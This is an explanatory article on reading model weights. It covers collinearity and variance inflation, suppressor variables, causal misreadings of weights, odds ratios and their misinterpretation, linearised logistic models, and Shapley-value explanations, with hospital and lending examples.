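Kunievsky simulated this with a million cases per set-up. In one, the outcome rose by 1 for each unit of the feature of interest and exponentially with a second feature. The feature of interest followed the same exponential curve. Least squares gave it a weight of 1.997, nearly double the true effect, because the regression could only fit a straight line to the second feature and attributed the rest of the curve to the feature of interest. In another set-up, the feature of interest had no effect but got a weight of −0.512. These curves are steep, and the figures show how large the error can get,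 not how large it usually is.

A more realistic case is a study of how parents' income relates to their child's years of schooling, with the parents' own schooling held constant. Average income rises roughly exponentially with schooling, so a straight line underestimates the income of the most educated parents, whose children also tend to stay in school longer. The weight on income therefore probably includes some of the influence of the parents' education.

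### Two features that move together

Suppose the hospital's analyst replaces age with the number of diagnoses on a patient's record, so that the two features are medicines and diagnoses. Both are standardised, and their correlation is 0.95 because patients with more diagnoses take more medicines. The correlation with nights in hospital is 0.60 for medicines and 0.50 for diagnoses. Both therefore go with longer stays, but least squares gives medicines a weight of 1.28 and diagnoses a weight of −0.72.

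The negative sign follows from the way least squares works. The squared error is smallest where its slope is zero, and for standardised data that condition gives one equation for each feature:

w₁ + 0.95w₂ = 0.60

0.95w₁ + w₂ = 0.50

In each equation, a feature's correlation with the target equals its own weight plus its share of the other feature's weight. Multiplying the second equation by 0.95 and subtracting it from the first leaves 0.0975w₁ = 0.125, so w₁ is 1.28. Putting that back into the second equation gives w₂ = 0.50 − 0.95 × 1.28 = −0.72. For any number of features, the solution is

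w = C⁻¹r

where C is the table of correlations between the features, C⁻¹ is its inverse and r is the list of their correlations with the target.

If diagnoses were correlated with nights only because they are correlated with medicines, their correlation with nights would be 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The actual correlation is 0.50, and the negative weight on diagnoses accounts for the difference.

The weight of −0.72 strictly means that, among patients who take the same number of medicines, those with one standard deviation more diagnoses have a predicted stay 3.6 nights *shorter*. But such patients are very rare, and the nurse has perhaps never met one. Among patients who take the same number of medicines, the spread of diagnoses is only 31% of its usual size, so on a bell curve fewer than one in a thousand would be that far above the average. The nurse has met many ordinary patients, for whom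 one standard deviation more diagnoses comes with 0.95 standard deviations more medicines. Their predicted stay changes by −0.72 + 0.95 × 1.28 = 0.50 standard deviations, which makes it 2.5 nights *longer*.

Statisticians measure the problem with the *variance inflation factor*, or VIF:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

The R² here measures how well the other features predict this one. In the example it is 0.95², or 0.9025, so the VIF is 10.3. The variance of each weight is 10.3 times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated, and its standard error is about 3.2 times as large. A common rule of thumb is that a VIF above 10 indicates severe collinearity.

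The data determine the sum of the two weights well but their difference poorly. The sum is (0.60 + 0.50) / 1.95 = 0.56, and the difference is (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.05 = 2.0. Dividing by 0.05 turns a small gap between the two correlations into a large gap between the weights. In another hospital where both features had a correlation of 0.55 with nights, the sum would still be 0.56, but each weight would be 0.28 and neither would be negative. Such changes in the weights barely affect how well the model predicts. Moving 0.5 of weight from medicines to diagnoses, which gives 0.78 and −0.22, only lowers the share of variance explained from 0.41 to 0.39.

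*Ridge regression* is the usual treatment. It adds a penalty for large weights to the squared error, and the solution becomes w = (C + αI)⁻¹r. This adds the penalty α to each 1 on the diagonal of the correlation table, so at a penalty of 0.1 the first equation reads 1.1w₁ + 0.95w₂ = 0.60. The results for the example are:

| Model | Weight on medicines | Weight on diagnoses | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
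| Least squares | 1.28 | −0.72 | 0.41 |
| Ridge, penalty 0.1 | 0.60 | −0.07 | 0.37 |
| Ridge, penalty 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Medicines only | 0.60 | none | 0.36 |

The penalty makes the weights smaller and more plausible, but the model somewhat less accurate. The weight on diagnoses also changes sign at a penalty of 0.14, and nothing about the patients makes 0.2 a more correct choice than 0.1. If a nurse asks whether more diagnoses mean a longer stay, the answer would depend on the penalty setting.

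### The same problem in real data

*The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how hard it is to interpret the weights when a regression has dozens of features, using two data sets. The first covers 21,263 superconductors, and the target is the temperature below which a material loses its electrical resistance. Its 81 features are the number of elements in the material and ten summary statistics for each of eight properties, such as atomic mass. The second covers 40,000 particles in a simulated glass-forming liquid, and the target is how far each particle moves. Its 60 features are six quantities, such as local density, each averaged over ten different distances. Both sets contain many near-duplicate features.

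The researchers first fitted least-squares models to ten cases per feature and repeated this on 500 random resamples. The models predicted well, but the weights varied so much that their spread was often at least as large as the average weight.

More data solved only part of the problem. With 200 cases per feature, the spread shrank and the models explained about 74% of the variance in unseen cases, nearly the same as in the cases used for fitting. But the average weights hardly changed, and neighbouring features still had weights of opposite sign. For example, the mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass carry almost the same information and correlate with the target in the same direction, but one had a positive weight and the other a negative one. The weighted mean of the atomic radius had one of the largest weights and a VIF of around 10,000. At that level the other features predict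 it with an R² of 0.9999, so a reader could mistake one of the most redundant features for one of the most important. The glass data had even higher VIFs.

A ridge penalty of 0.1 made the weights much steadier and removed most of the alternation. Sharma and colleagues also prove that a penalty α keeps a ridge version of the VIF at or below 1/(4α), so a penalty of 0.025 is enough to keep it at or below 10. Five other data sets, on subjects such as wine quality and household energy use, showed the same pattern.

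Even with ridge, the weights are not a reliable measure of importance. Their pattern can change a lot with the penalty while predictions stay almost the same, and the penalty that predicts best isn't necessarily the best one for interpretation. As the penalty grows, the weights also shrink and become nearly proportional to each feature's correlation with the target. Sensible-looking signs are therefore partly a result of the penalty, and a reader could get them from the correlations without fitting a model.

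These are extreme cases. A points score with nine factors will not have a VIF of 10,000, and Sharma and colleagues show the alternating signs only in the two physics data sets. A lender's model with dozens of overlapping measures of the same account is closer to these extremes.

They conclude that analysts should choose fewer features, for example by dropping those with very high VIFs. This helps, but Salih and Wang note that clinicians often want to keep every feature because each has its own clinical meaning. Huber and colleagues also warn that an automatic method may drop a cause and keep its consequence.

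Another option is to stop ranking near-duplicates. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable across refits and complete (ordering every pair) all at once. Allowing ties removes the conflict. The hospital would then tell the nurse that medicines and diagnoses together predict a longer stay, and that the data barely separate the two.

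### Features that help without being related to the target

Diagnoses at least have some relationship with the length of a stay. A feature can also get a large weight when it has none. A *suppressor variable* is a feature unrelated to the target that improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. (Statisticians have defined the term in several conflicting ways, and some would also count the diagnoses.)

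Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a minimal case:

X₁ = Y − X₂

Suppose X₁ = Y − X₂, where Y is the target and X₂ has no relationship with it. Rearranging gives Y = X₁ + X₂, so the best linear model gives both features a weight of 1 and predicts perfectly. If X₂ and Y have the same variance, X₁ alone explains half of the variance in Y and X₂ alone explains none, although their equal weights make them look equally important.

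In their medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. As an invented illustration, suppose a healthy person's pressure is 100 plus half their age. A reading of 150 is then 35 points above normal for a 30-year-old but only 15 for a 70-year-old. A good model subtracts half a point for each year of age, which gives age a negative weight. A doctor who sees that weight might conclude that older people are protected from the disease, even though it is equally common at every age.

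Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, have an example that makes the logic easier to follow. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and the glucose reading is:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates eaten + 40 if the patient has diabetes + noise

After 120 grams of carbohydrates, a healthy patient should have a reading of 133 (85 + 48). After 20 grams, a healthy patient should be at about 93 and a patient with diabetes at 133. A reading of 133 is therefore evidence for diabetes after a small breakfast and against it after a large one. A model that takes account of both the reading and the carbohydrates gives carbohydrates a negative weight, even though eating one large breakfast does not prevent diabetes.

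This can happen even when the two features are not near-duplicates. The VIF is 2 in the X₁ = Y − X₂ case and about 1.3 in the breakfast case, both far below the usual warning level.

A suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the weights for two features that share correlated noise. The suppressor's weight is −c × s₁/s₂ times the informative feature's weight, where c is the correlation of the noise and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations in the two features. With c = 0.8, s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times the informative feature's in size. If both features are standardised, the suppressor's weight is always smaller, because its size is the informative feature's weight times the correlation between the two features,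 but it can still come close.

### Facts about the model and facts about the world

People use explanations to check whether a model relies on sensible facts, to discover what is linked to a disease, or to find something they can change. For all of these purposes, a feature marked as important must at least have some statistical relationship with the target. Haufe and colleagues conclude from these cases that weights don't guarantee this, even in the best possible linear model, and that neural networks have the same problem. Many popular methods for explaining complex models don't guarantee it either, and some of them simply return the weights when the model is linear.

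Haufe and colleagues therefore reject the common division between "interpretable" models, which supposedly need no explanation, and complex models, which do. Both the standard reading of a linear model and explanation methods assume that the model's features are unrelated. They concede that a model with few features leaves less to investigate, but any of those features could still be a suppressor. If they are right, a small, stable set of weights can still mislead, which weakens the European Central Bank's case for exempting credit models.

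A weight correctly describes what the model computes. If X₂ rises by one and X₁ stays fixed, the model's output rises by one, and we can confirm this without knowing anything about causes. The mistake is to read the weight as a fact about the world. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, similarly argue that the right explanation depends on its use, and they tested two uses.

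In the first, on lending, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to loans from LendingClub, an online lender, and ranked each applicant's features in two ways. One ranking used only the model's weights and how far the applicant's values were from the average. The other shared credit among correlated features, which can give credit even to a feature that the model doesn't contain. The researchers then set the features to their average values one by one, in the order of each ranking. Following the ranking based on weights lowered the predicted log-odds of default much faster. That ranking is the right one for an applicant who wants to know what would change the lender's score.

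In the second use, in biology, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. This time, the ranking that shared credit found more of the 40 genes. The regression had picked some genes from each correlated group and left out others that were just as informative.

The lending test measured only the model's score. An applicant who lowers their score may not have become more likely to repay. Haufe and colleagues make the same objection to advice based on what would change a model's output. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes model audit from scientific inference and argues that current methods confuse the two.

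Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about how readers interpret the weights. The reply is right that the weights contain no error, but few people read them as pure arithmetic. A doctor who checks whether a model "makes sense" compares its weights with medical knowledge, and might reject the blood-pressure model because of its negative weight on age, even though that weight makes the model more accurate.

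The same confusion can affect checks for discrimination. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a marker for a disease whose normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. An accurate model needs a weight on sex to subtract that difference. An auditor might take the weight as evidence of bias and have the feature removed. Removing it would create a bias, because the model would then give higher scores to whichever sex has the higher normal level.

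### Reading weights as causes

When people read a weight as a fact about the world, they most often treat it as a causal effect. Medical papers often list all the weights of a regression in their second table. In 2013 the epidemiologists Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland popularised the name "Table 2 fallacy" for reading every weight in such a table as the causal effect of its feature. Carlin and Moreno‐Betancur say that no reasonable assumptions would make all the weights in one model causal effects at the same time.

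For example, suppose that each unit of smoking adds 2 units of lung damage, and that the severity of an illness is 1 × smoking + 3 × lung damage. A regression with both features gives weights of 1 and 3. The 3 is the whole effect of lung damage. The whole effect of smoking is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7, but its weight is only 1, because holding lung damage constant excludes the harm that smoking does through the lungs. If the analyst leaves lung damage out, the weight of smoking is 7, but lung damage then has no weight. *Reflection on modern methods* states the general rule that estimating the effect of a different feature usually requires a different model.

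Holding a feature equal can also make two unrelated things look linked. Eating breakfast and having diabetes are unrelated, but both raise glucose. Among patients with the same glucose reading, those who ate less are more likely to have diabetes. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that a single model holds the same set of features equal for every row of the table, even though this may be right for one row and wrong for the next.

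The mistake has had practical consequences. *Lost without a cause* describes a study of COVID-19 deaths among 17 million people that put age, health habits and existing illnesses into one regression. Current smokers appeared to have a lower risk than people who had never smoked, probably in part because smoking causes some of the illnesses in the model, as in the lung-damage example. The researchers warned against interpreting the results causally, but readers, and at times the researchers themselves, did so. Policies based on such interpretations may have increased the risk for vulnerable people.

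Carlin and Moreno‐Betancur also looked at three of Carlin's own early studies and, briefly, at mainstream clinical journals. They conclude that researchers misinterpret weights and often fit regressions without a clear purpose. These problems don't matter if a hospital only wants to predict severity, because the smoking model predicts it equally well whether or not anyone understands the weights.

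### Checks for a reader of weights

Many of these problems become visible when a reader sees each weight beside the feature's own correlation with the target and its VIF. A nurse or loan officer rarely has the data to calculate these figures, but the supplier of a model does and could add them to any table of weights. For the standardised features in two of the examples, they are:

| Feature | Correlation with the target | Weight | VIF |
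|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 0.60 | 1.28 | 10.3 |
| Diagnoses | 0.50 | −0.72 | 10.3 |
| X₁ in X₁ = Y − X₂ | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2.0 |
| X₂ in X₁ = Y − X₂ | 0 | 1.00 | 2.0 |

It helps to compare each weight with the feature's correlation with the target. If the signs differ, or if the weight is large and the correlation is near zero, the weight is probably correcting for another feature. Haufe and colleagues recommend a related method called Pattern, which calculates how each feature varies with the model's *output*. It gives the suppressors in their examples a value of zero. But a zero is no reason to drop a feature, since the model may need it to cancel noise. Martin and Haufe add that checking one feature at a time misses features that matter only in combination, such as two switches that turn on a light when their positions differ.

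A feature's variance inflation factor (VIF) is worth checking because it identifies near-duplicates, though it can miss suppressors, as the table shows. A VIF of 10 means that the other features predict this feature with an R² of 0.90.

The analyst can **refit the model on resampled data** and count how often each weight changes sign. Each resample has as many cases as the original data, drawn at random with repeats allowed. Sharma and colleagues did this 500 times. Frequent changes mean that the sign is unreliable. Stability is weaker evidence that a sign is reliable, because with enough data the misleading signs in the superconductor and glass models were also stable.

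Removing one feature from a model can show how much another feature's weight depends on it. Dropping medicines from the hospital's model, for example, changes the weight on diagnoses from −0.72 to 0.50. When a weight depends this much on another feature, it is safer to read the two weights together. In the full model, the weights on diagnoses and medicines sum to 0.56, so the prediction rises by 0.56 standard deviations when both features rise by one standard deviation.

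Kunievsky suggests plotting the feature against the other features to find curved relationships, which none of the other checks is designed to detect. If the plot shows a clear curve, the analyst can add a curved term for the other feature and see whether the weight changes.

Someone who wants to know whether cutting a patient's medicines would shorten the stay should first list what influences the number of medicines and what the medicines influence. The analyst can then fit a model for that question alone, one that holds constant the factors that affect both the medicines and the length of stay, and leaves out anything else the medicines affect.

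## Reading the weights of a logistic classifier

The hypothetical lender's model gives each missed payment a weight of 0.8. One more missed payment therefore adds 0.8 to the log-odds of default, rather than to the prediction itself, as it would in a linear regression. Few loan officers find log-odds intuitive, so readers have to convert the weight to a more familiar scale themselves. Logistic weights also share the difficulties of linear weights, such as correlated features.

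### From a weight to a probability

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), so adding a weight w to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^w. This multiplier is the *odds ratio*. For a missed payment it is e^0.8, or about 2.2. Two lines of arithmetic then lead back to a probability:

new odds = e^w × p / (1 − p)

new probability = new odds / (1 + new odds)

An applicant with no missed payments who is using 60% of their credit limit has a 0.23 probability of default, so the odds are 0.23/0.77, or 0.30. One missed payment raises the odds to 0.67, and 0.67/1.67 gives a probability of 0.40. For an applicant using only 20% of their limit, one missed payment raises the probability from 0.08 to 0.17. The missed payment adds 17 percentage points for the first applicant and about half that for the second.

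The same weight can move one person across a decision threshold and leave another below it. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, imagine a model that labels anyone with a probability of 0.5 or above "high-risk". Two people, Alice and Bob, are both told that a certain feature has a weight of 1.61, which is an odds ratio of 5. If that feature rises by one unit, Alice's odds go from 0.11 to 0.56, and her probability from 0.10 to 0.36. Bob's odds go from 0.33 to 1.67, and his probability from 0.25 to 0.63, so only Bob becomes high-risk.

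With the same weight of 1.61, other starting points give:

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in percentage points | After divided by before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 26 | 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 38 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 33 | 1.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 8 | 1.1 |

The odds grow fivefold in every row, but the change in probability (third column) and the ratio of probabilities (last column) both vary. It is therefore a mistake to read an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities, or a weight as a fixed change in probability.

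The change in probability is largest in the middle because the logistic curve is steepest there. Its slope at probability p is the weight times p(1 − p), which is a quarter of the weight at 0.5 and about a hundredth of it at 0.01. Dividing a weight by four therefore gives an upper limit on how much a one-unit increase in the input can change the probability. One missed payment, with its weight of 0.8, can add at most 20 percentage points to anyone's probability of default.

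### Odds ratios mistaken for ratios of probabilities

A feature with an odds ratio of 5 multiplies the odds of the outcome by five, but someone who hears that figure may well conclude that the feature makes the outcome five times as likely. This is nearly right for rare outcomes because, as Norton, Dowd and Maciejewski explain in *Odds Ratios* (2018), odds and probability are almost the same when the probability is small. A probability of 0.05 corresponds to odds of 0.053, but a probability of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 0.43. For common outcomes, the mistake can produce an impossible probability, such as 1.25 when the starting probability is 0.25.

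In 1999 the *New York Times* and other outlets reported that Black and female patients were "40 percent less likely" to get a referral for heart tests. *Hidden* (2024) gives this as an example of misleading reporting. The figure came from an odds ratio of 0.6. If doctors refer 90% of one group, an odds ratio of 0.6 means that they refer 84% of the other, so a referral is about 6% less likely. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* (2019) discusses a subsidy for malaria tests with an odds ratio of 2.7, where people who got the subsidy were only 1.45 times as likely to take a test. It warns that even if researchers write "2.7 times the odds", journalists and other readers will naturally take that to mean 2.7 times as likely.

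Researchers make the same mistake in print. *What's the Risk* (George, Stead and Ganti, 2020) cites a review of 151 studies in obstetrics and gynaecology, 26% of which misread odds ratios as ratios of probabilities. A later review of obesity research found a rate of 23%. The problem seems smaller in prominent trials. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) examined 193 trials with a yes-or-no main outcome, published in 2008 in five leading medical journals. Only 24 gave an odds ratio for that outcome, and in five of those the odds ratio differed from the ratio of probabilities by more than 100%.

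Surveys show that doctors also find odds ratios harder to interpret than ratios of probabilities. *Medicine Residents’ Understanding of the Biostatistics and Results in the Medical Literature*, by Windish, Huot and Green, reports a 2006 test of 277 trainee doctors in Connecticut. 82% could interpret a ratio of probabilities, but only 37% could interpret an odds ratio from a regression with several features. Each figure comes from a single multiple-choice question, and the second question also required the trainees to understand what it means to adjust for other features, so the gap may exaggerate how hard odds themselves are.

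Mavros, Alexiou and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding of Statistical Terms Routinely Used in Meta-Analyses*, put similar questions to 315 published biomedical researchers. Of these, 71% interpreted a ratio of probabilities correctly and 51% interpreted an odds ratio correctly. But the questions tested only whether there was an effect and in which direction. The odds ratio question required researchers to see that a new drug with an odds ratio of 0.61 for *curing* an infection was worse than the old drug. Some may have answered incorrectly because a ratio below 1 usually indicates a benefit in medicine. The reviews of published studies are better evidence that professionals misjudge the size of effects.

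### Replacing the curve with a line

There is less evidence on how often professionals mistake a weight for a fixed change in probability, though researchers evidently expect it. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026), which examines how language models answer financial questions, warns readers against it. In its regression, the weight for reasoning steps is 0.332, so each extra step raises the odds of a correct answer by 39%. If the chance of a correct answer is 80%, one more step raises it to only 85%.

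Dervovic and colleagues propose to change the model so that the fixed-change reading becomes correct. Their *linearised additive model* takes the log-odds z from an existing logistic regression and uses a straight line in place of the curve:

p = 0.5 + z / 5.2

The analyst can divide each weight by 5.2, without fitting the model again, to get the change in probability for one more unit of the feature. The weight of 1.61 becomes 31 percentage points for both Alice and Bob. Any predicted probability below 0 is set to 0, and any above 1 is set to 1.

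Dervovic and colleagues add the 31 points to the original probabilities, which takes Alice to 0.41 and Bob to 0.56. Strictly, the line also changes the starting points, to 0.08 and 0.29, so Alice ends at 0.39 and Bob at 0.60, but their labels are the same either way.

The figure of 5.2 comes from minimizing the squared gap between the line and the curve. Dervovic and colleagues prove that no other function made of three straight pieces has a smaller gap. But their proof counts every value of the log-odds equally, so a lender whose applicants are mostly low-risk might get a better fit from a different line.

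The lender would also have to move its cut-off from 0.30 to 0.34, because the line gives 0.34 to an applicant with a logistic probability of 0.30. If the lender kept refusing everyone the line puts above 0.30, it would turn away people whose probability of default is between 0.26 and 0.30, and on average it makes money on them.

### A test on a bank's AI staff

To find out whether the line is easier to reason about, Dervovic and colleagues sent a survey to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own employer, the bank JPMorgan. Forty-six responded, and the analysis covers the 36 who got through the training examples and answered more than 35% of the test scenarios.

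Each scenario showed two small models, A and B, with an intercept and two weights each. Model B was a logistic regression and model A was its linearised version, but the survey didn't identify either. Respondents first saw three training examples, which showed how the outputs moved as a feature changed. In each of the six test scenarios they saw the weights, a starting case and both models' outputs for it. The survey then changed one feature and set two tasks for each model:

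1. Does the output rise or fall?
2. Does it change by about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3? (Respondents could also choose "I don't know".)

In one scenario the first feature rose by 3.455. Model A gave it a weight of 0.058, so its output rose by 3.455 × 0.058, or 0.20. Model B gave it a weight of 0.301, which added 1.04 to the log-odds and raised the output from 0.09 to 0.21, so the closest option for the change was 0.1. In another scenario the feature rose by the same amount from a different starting point. Model A's output again rose by 0.20, but model B's rose from 0.69 to 0.86, so the closest option was 0.2.

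Respondents were more often right about the direction of the change for the linearised model than for the logistic model, by 3 to 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval). For the size of the change, the difference was 23 to 50 points. Most answers about size were right for the linearised model. For the logistic model, "I don't know" was the most common answer, followed by wrong answers, and only a few were right. When asked which model was easier to reason about, 13 respondents chose the linearised model, one chose the logistic model, and most chose neither.

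The gap on size is too large to be a fluke, even with 36 people, but its meaning is less clear. Dervovic and colleagues conclude that skilled people cannot reliably reproduce what a small logistic regression does. But their respondents weren't told that model B was a logistic regression, so even someone who knew the conversion by heart had to guess from the training examples that it applied. Calculators were allowed, but the survey instructions suggested relying on intuition rather than spending much time on calculations. Under those conditions, people will do better with a model that needs one multiplication than with one that needs exponentials. The many "I don't know" answers suggest that respondents saw the difficulty and did not confidently misread the weights.

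The result on direction is odd because the sign of the weight gives the same answer for both models. The paper's main text says that respondents had no reason to think the models were related, but the survey told them that a mathematical transformation connected the two.

All the respondents were volunteers from one company, and AI staff may reason about weights differently from loan officers or nurses. Dervovic and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, because they had proposed the same remedy two years earlier in *Rethinking Log Odds* (2022). Nobody seems to have published a replication.

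### What the line costs

Dervovic and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on 24 credit and bankruptcy data sets. The typical loss of AUC was 0.000 for a plain logistic regression and 0.003 for two more flexible additive models. Small losses are expected because AUC depends only on how a model orders the cases, and the line keeps that order except among cases it rounds to 0 or 1.

Thirteen of the 24 data sets are subsets of one LendingClub file, so the collection is less varied than its size suggests. On 12 of those subsets, the plain regression had an AUC of 0.56 or less, barely above chance, so it had little accuracy to lose. The data sets on which it worked well are more informative. Its AUC fell from 0.926 to 0.923 on Australian credit applications and stayed at 0.76 on German ones.

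Calibration worsened more. To measure it, Dervovic and colleagues sorted the predictions into 15 bands and compared each band's average prediction with the share of cases in which the outcome occurred. Linearising raised the average gap by about 0.005 and the largest gap by about 0.03. These increases are small, but calibration was often already poor before linearising, with an average gap of around 0.2.

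They attribute the loss to false certainty. The line reaches 0 at log-odds of −2.6, where the logistic probability is still 7%, and 1 at +2.6, where it is 93%. The linearised model therefore outputs 0% for every risk below 7% and 100% for every risk above 93%. This affected 0.1% of the German applications and 47% of the Australian ones with the plain regression, and over 80% of every LendingClub slice with one of the flexible models.

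A lender that would grant the loan either way might not care whether an applicant's risk is 2% or 6%, but a surgeon does care about such differences. If most patients' risk of dying is only a few per cent, the linearised model would put it at zero for most of them. Dervovic and colleagues suggest stopping the output just short of 0 and 1, or using a flatter line, which fits the curve less well. They advise against the method where differences between extreme risks matter.

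### Average effects and worked cases

The more established remedy keeps the logistic model and summarises what a feature does to its probabilities. For a yes-or-no feature, the *average marginal effect* is:

AME = average over all cases of (p if the feature is present − p if it is absent)

For a categorical feature such as ethnicity, *Predictors and Socio-Demographic Disparities in STEM Degree Outcomes* (2024) compares the predicted outcomes when all students are set to Black and then to White, regardless of their actual ethnicity. For a numerical feature, analysts average the effect of a small change or of one extra unit. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports average effects because the weights are in log-odds, and *Follow or Surpass?* (2026) also reports them in its study of influence among jazz trumpeters.

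For Alice and Bob, the average marginal effect is 32 percentage points, halfway between 26 and 38. Used as a forecast for each of them, it is off by about 6 points, while the linearised model is off by about 3:

| What the reader relies on | Alice, from 0.10 | Bob, from 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Full logistic calculation | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Linearised model | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Average marginal effect | 0.42 | 0.57 |
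| Odds ratio misread as a ratio of probabilities | 0.50 | 1.25 |

Another advantage of an average marginal effect over a weight is that it can stay the same when a feature is left out of the model. Norton and Dowd (2017), in *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models*, point out that a feature has no single odds ratio, because the ratio depends on what else is in the model, even when the features are unrelated. Suppose a treatment has an odds ratio of 5 in each of two equally large groups of patients. It raises the chance of recovery from 0.10 to 0.36 in one group and from 0.50 to 0.83 in the other. Across all patients, the chance rises from 0.30 to 0.60, which is an odds ratio of 3.4. An analyst who leaves the group out of the model gets a weight of 1.23 instead of 1.61, although the treatment works the same way. The average marginal effect is about 30 percentage points in both models.

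Some statisticians want to keep a ratio. In *Marginal Odds Ratios*, Karlson and Jann (2023) calculate the odds ratio from the average probabilities, which gives the 3.4 whether or not the group is in the model. *A note on two novel easy-to-interpret feature effect measures* (2025) extends the idea to any classifier and adds a ratio of average probabilities, here 2.0, which a reader can safely call "twice as likely". The training company Statistical Horizons argues that ordinary odds ratios are reasonably interpretable, and that anyone who dislikes them can get effects on the probability scale from the same logistic model. That is a fair reply to the case for linearising, since software can do the conversion.

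Averages still say little about one person. Adding 32 points to a probability of 0.90 gives more than 1, and a bank with riskier customers would get a different average from the same weights. A short table of worked cases avoids both problems, because each row comes from the full logistic calculation. For the lender's missed payment it could read:

| Applicant | Before one more missed payment | After |
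|---|---|---|
| No missed payments, 20% of limit in use | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| No missed payments, 60% of limit in use | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| One missed payment, 60% of limit in use | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A loan officer can see that the second applicant crosses the cut-off of 0.30 and the first does not. Some evidence suggests that before-and-after figures change professional judgement. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well* (2013), 68% of general practitioners said they would take a drug that cut their risk of cardiovascular death by 50%. Only 18% said so when the same benefit was described as a rise from 98% to 99% in the chance of avoiding such a death. The second wording also referred to avoiding death instead of dying, so the figures may not explain the whole difference.

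Such a table covers only the cases it lists, and when there are dozens of features, the analyst has to choose which to show. The most useful rows are probably those near the cut-off, where one more unit of a feature can change the decision.

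## Explaining the result in a single case

A table of worked cases shows a loan officer how the model treats typical applicants. The applicant whom the lender refused at 0.40 wants to know what counted against them in particular, and the officer may have to tell them. The usual method splits the score into *contributions*, each of which is the part of one case's score that belongs to one feature:

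contribution = weight × (value − reference value)

The reference values come from a *reference case*, the real or average case to which the explanation compares the case at hand. The contributions add up to the difference between the two cases' scores. The intercept cancels because both scores contain it.

Suppose the lender's average applicant has missed 0.5 payments and uses 40% of their credit limit. Their log-odds of default are −3 + 0.4 + 1.2 = −1.4. The refused applicant, with one missed payment and 60% of the limit in use, has log-odds of −0.4. The missed payment contributes 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 and the credit in use contributes 0.3 × (6 − 4) = 0.6. These add up to 1.0, the difference between the two applicants' log-odds.

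The figures of 0.8 and 1.8 that the loan officer could read straight off the formula are contributions too. Their reference case is a person with no missed payments and no credit in use. A different reference case can even reverse the order:

| Reference case | Missed payment | Credit in use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments, 0% of limit in use | 0.80 | 1.80 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 missed payments, 40% of limit in use | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
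| 0.2 missed payments, 50% of limit in use | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.94 |

The model, the applicant and the probability of 0.40 are the same in every row. An explanation that gives the contributions without the reference case is therefore incomplete.

### Shapley values for a linear model

Many programs that explain single predictions report *Shapley values*. They come from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide winnings among players who had earned them together. To apply them to a model, a program starts from the reference case and switches the features to their actual values one at a time. It notes how far the prediction moves at each step, and then averages each feature's steps over all the orders in which it could have switched them:

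Shapley value of a feature = average over all orders of (prediction just after switching it − prediction just before)

The order of switching matters in a complex model because the effect of one feature can depend on the others. In a linear regression, switching a feature always changes the sum by its weight times the difference between its actual and reference values, whatever the program has switched already. The average over all orders is therefore the contribution defined above.

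In a logistic regression, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the applicant's difference from the average when the output is the log-odds, but not when it is the probability. The average applicant in the second row of the table has a probability of default of 0.20. Switching the missed payments to the refused applicant's value raises it by 7 percentage points if done first and by 9 if done second, so their Shapley value is 8 points. Switching the credit in use adds 11 points if done first and 13 if done second, for an average of 12. The two Shapley values add up to the 20 points between the average applicant and the refused one.

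Whether the shortcut works also depends on how the program treats the features it has not switched yet. The simplest option is to leave them at their reference values, and then the shortcut works even if the features are correlated. Some programs instead estimate them from the features already switched, and then the shortcut works in general only if the features are unrelated.

The hospital model with medicines and diagnoses shows how much this matters. Its standardised weights were 1.28 and −0.72, an odd pair that came from the strong correlation between the two features. Take a patient who is one standard deviation above average on both:

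| Treatment of the features not yet switched | Medicines | Diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left at the average | +6.4 nights | −3.6 nights | +2.8 nights |
| Estimated from the other feature | +1.7 nights | +1.2 nights | +2.8 nights |

In the second row, a program given only the patient's diagnoses already predicts many medicines, so it attributes a longer stay to the diagnoses. Chen and colleagues compared these two methods, and the right choice again depends on what the explanation is for.

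### Two comparison groups and two different reasons

Credit scorecards usually turn the weighted sum into points, with more points for lower risk. Suppose a refused applicant scores 40 points on payment history, 20 on credit use and 15 on account age. The lender can compare them with everyone who applies or with the people who only just passed:

| | Payment history | Credit use | Account age | Total |
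|---|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 40 | 20 | 15 | 75 |
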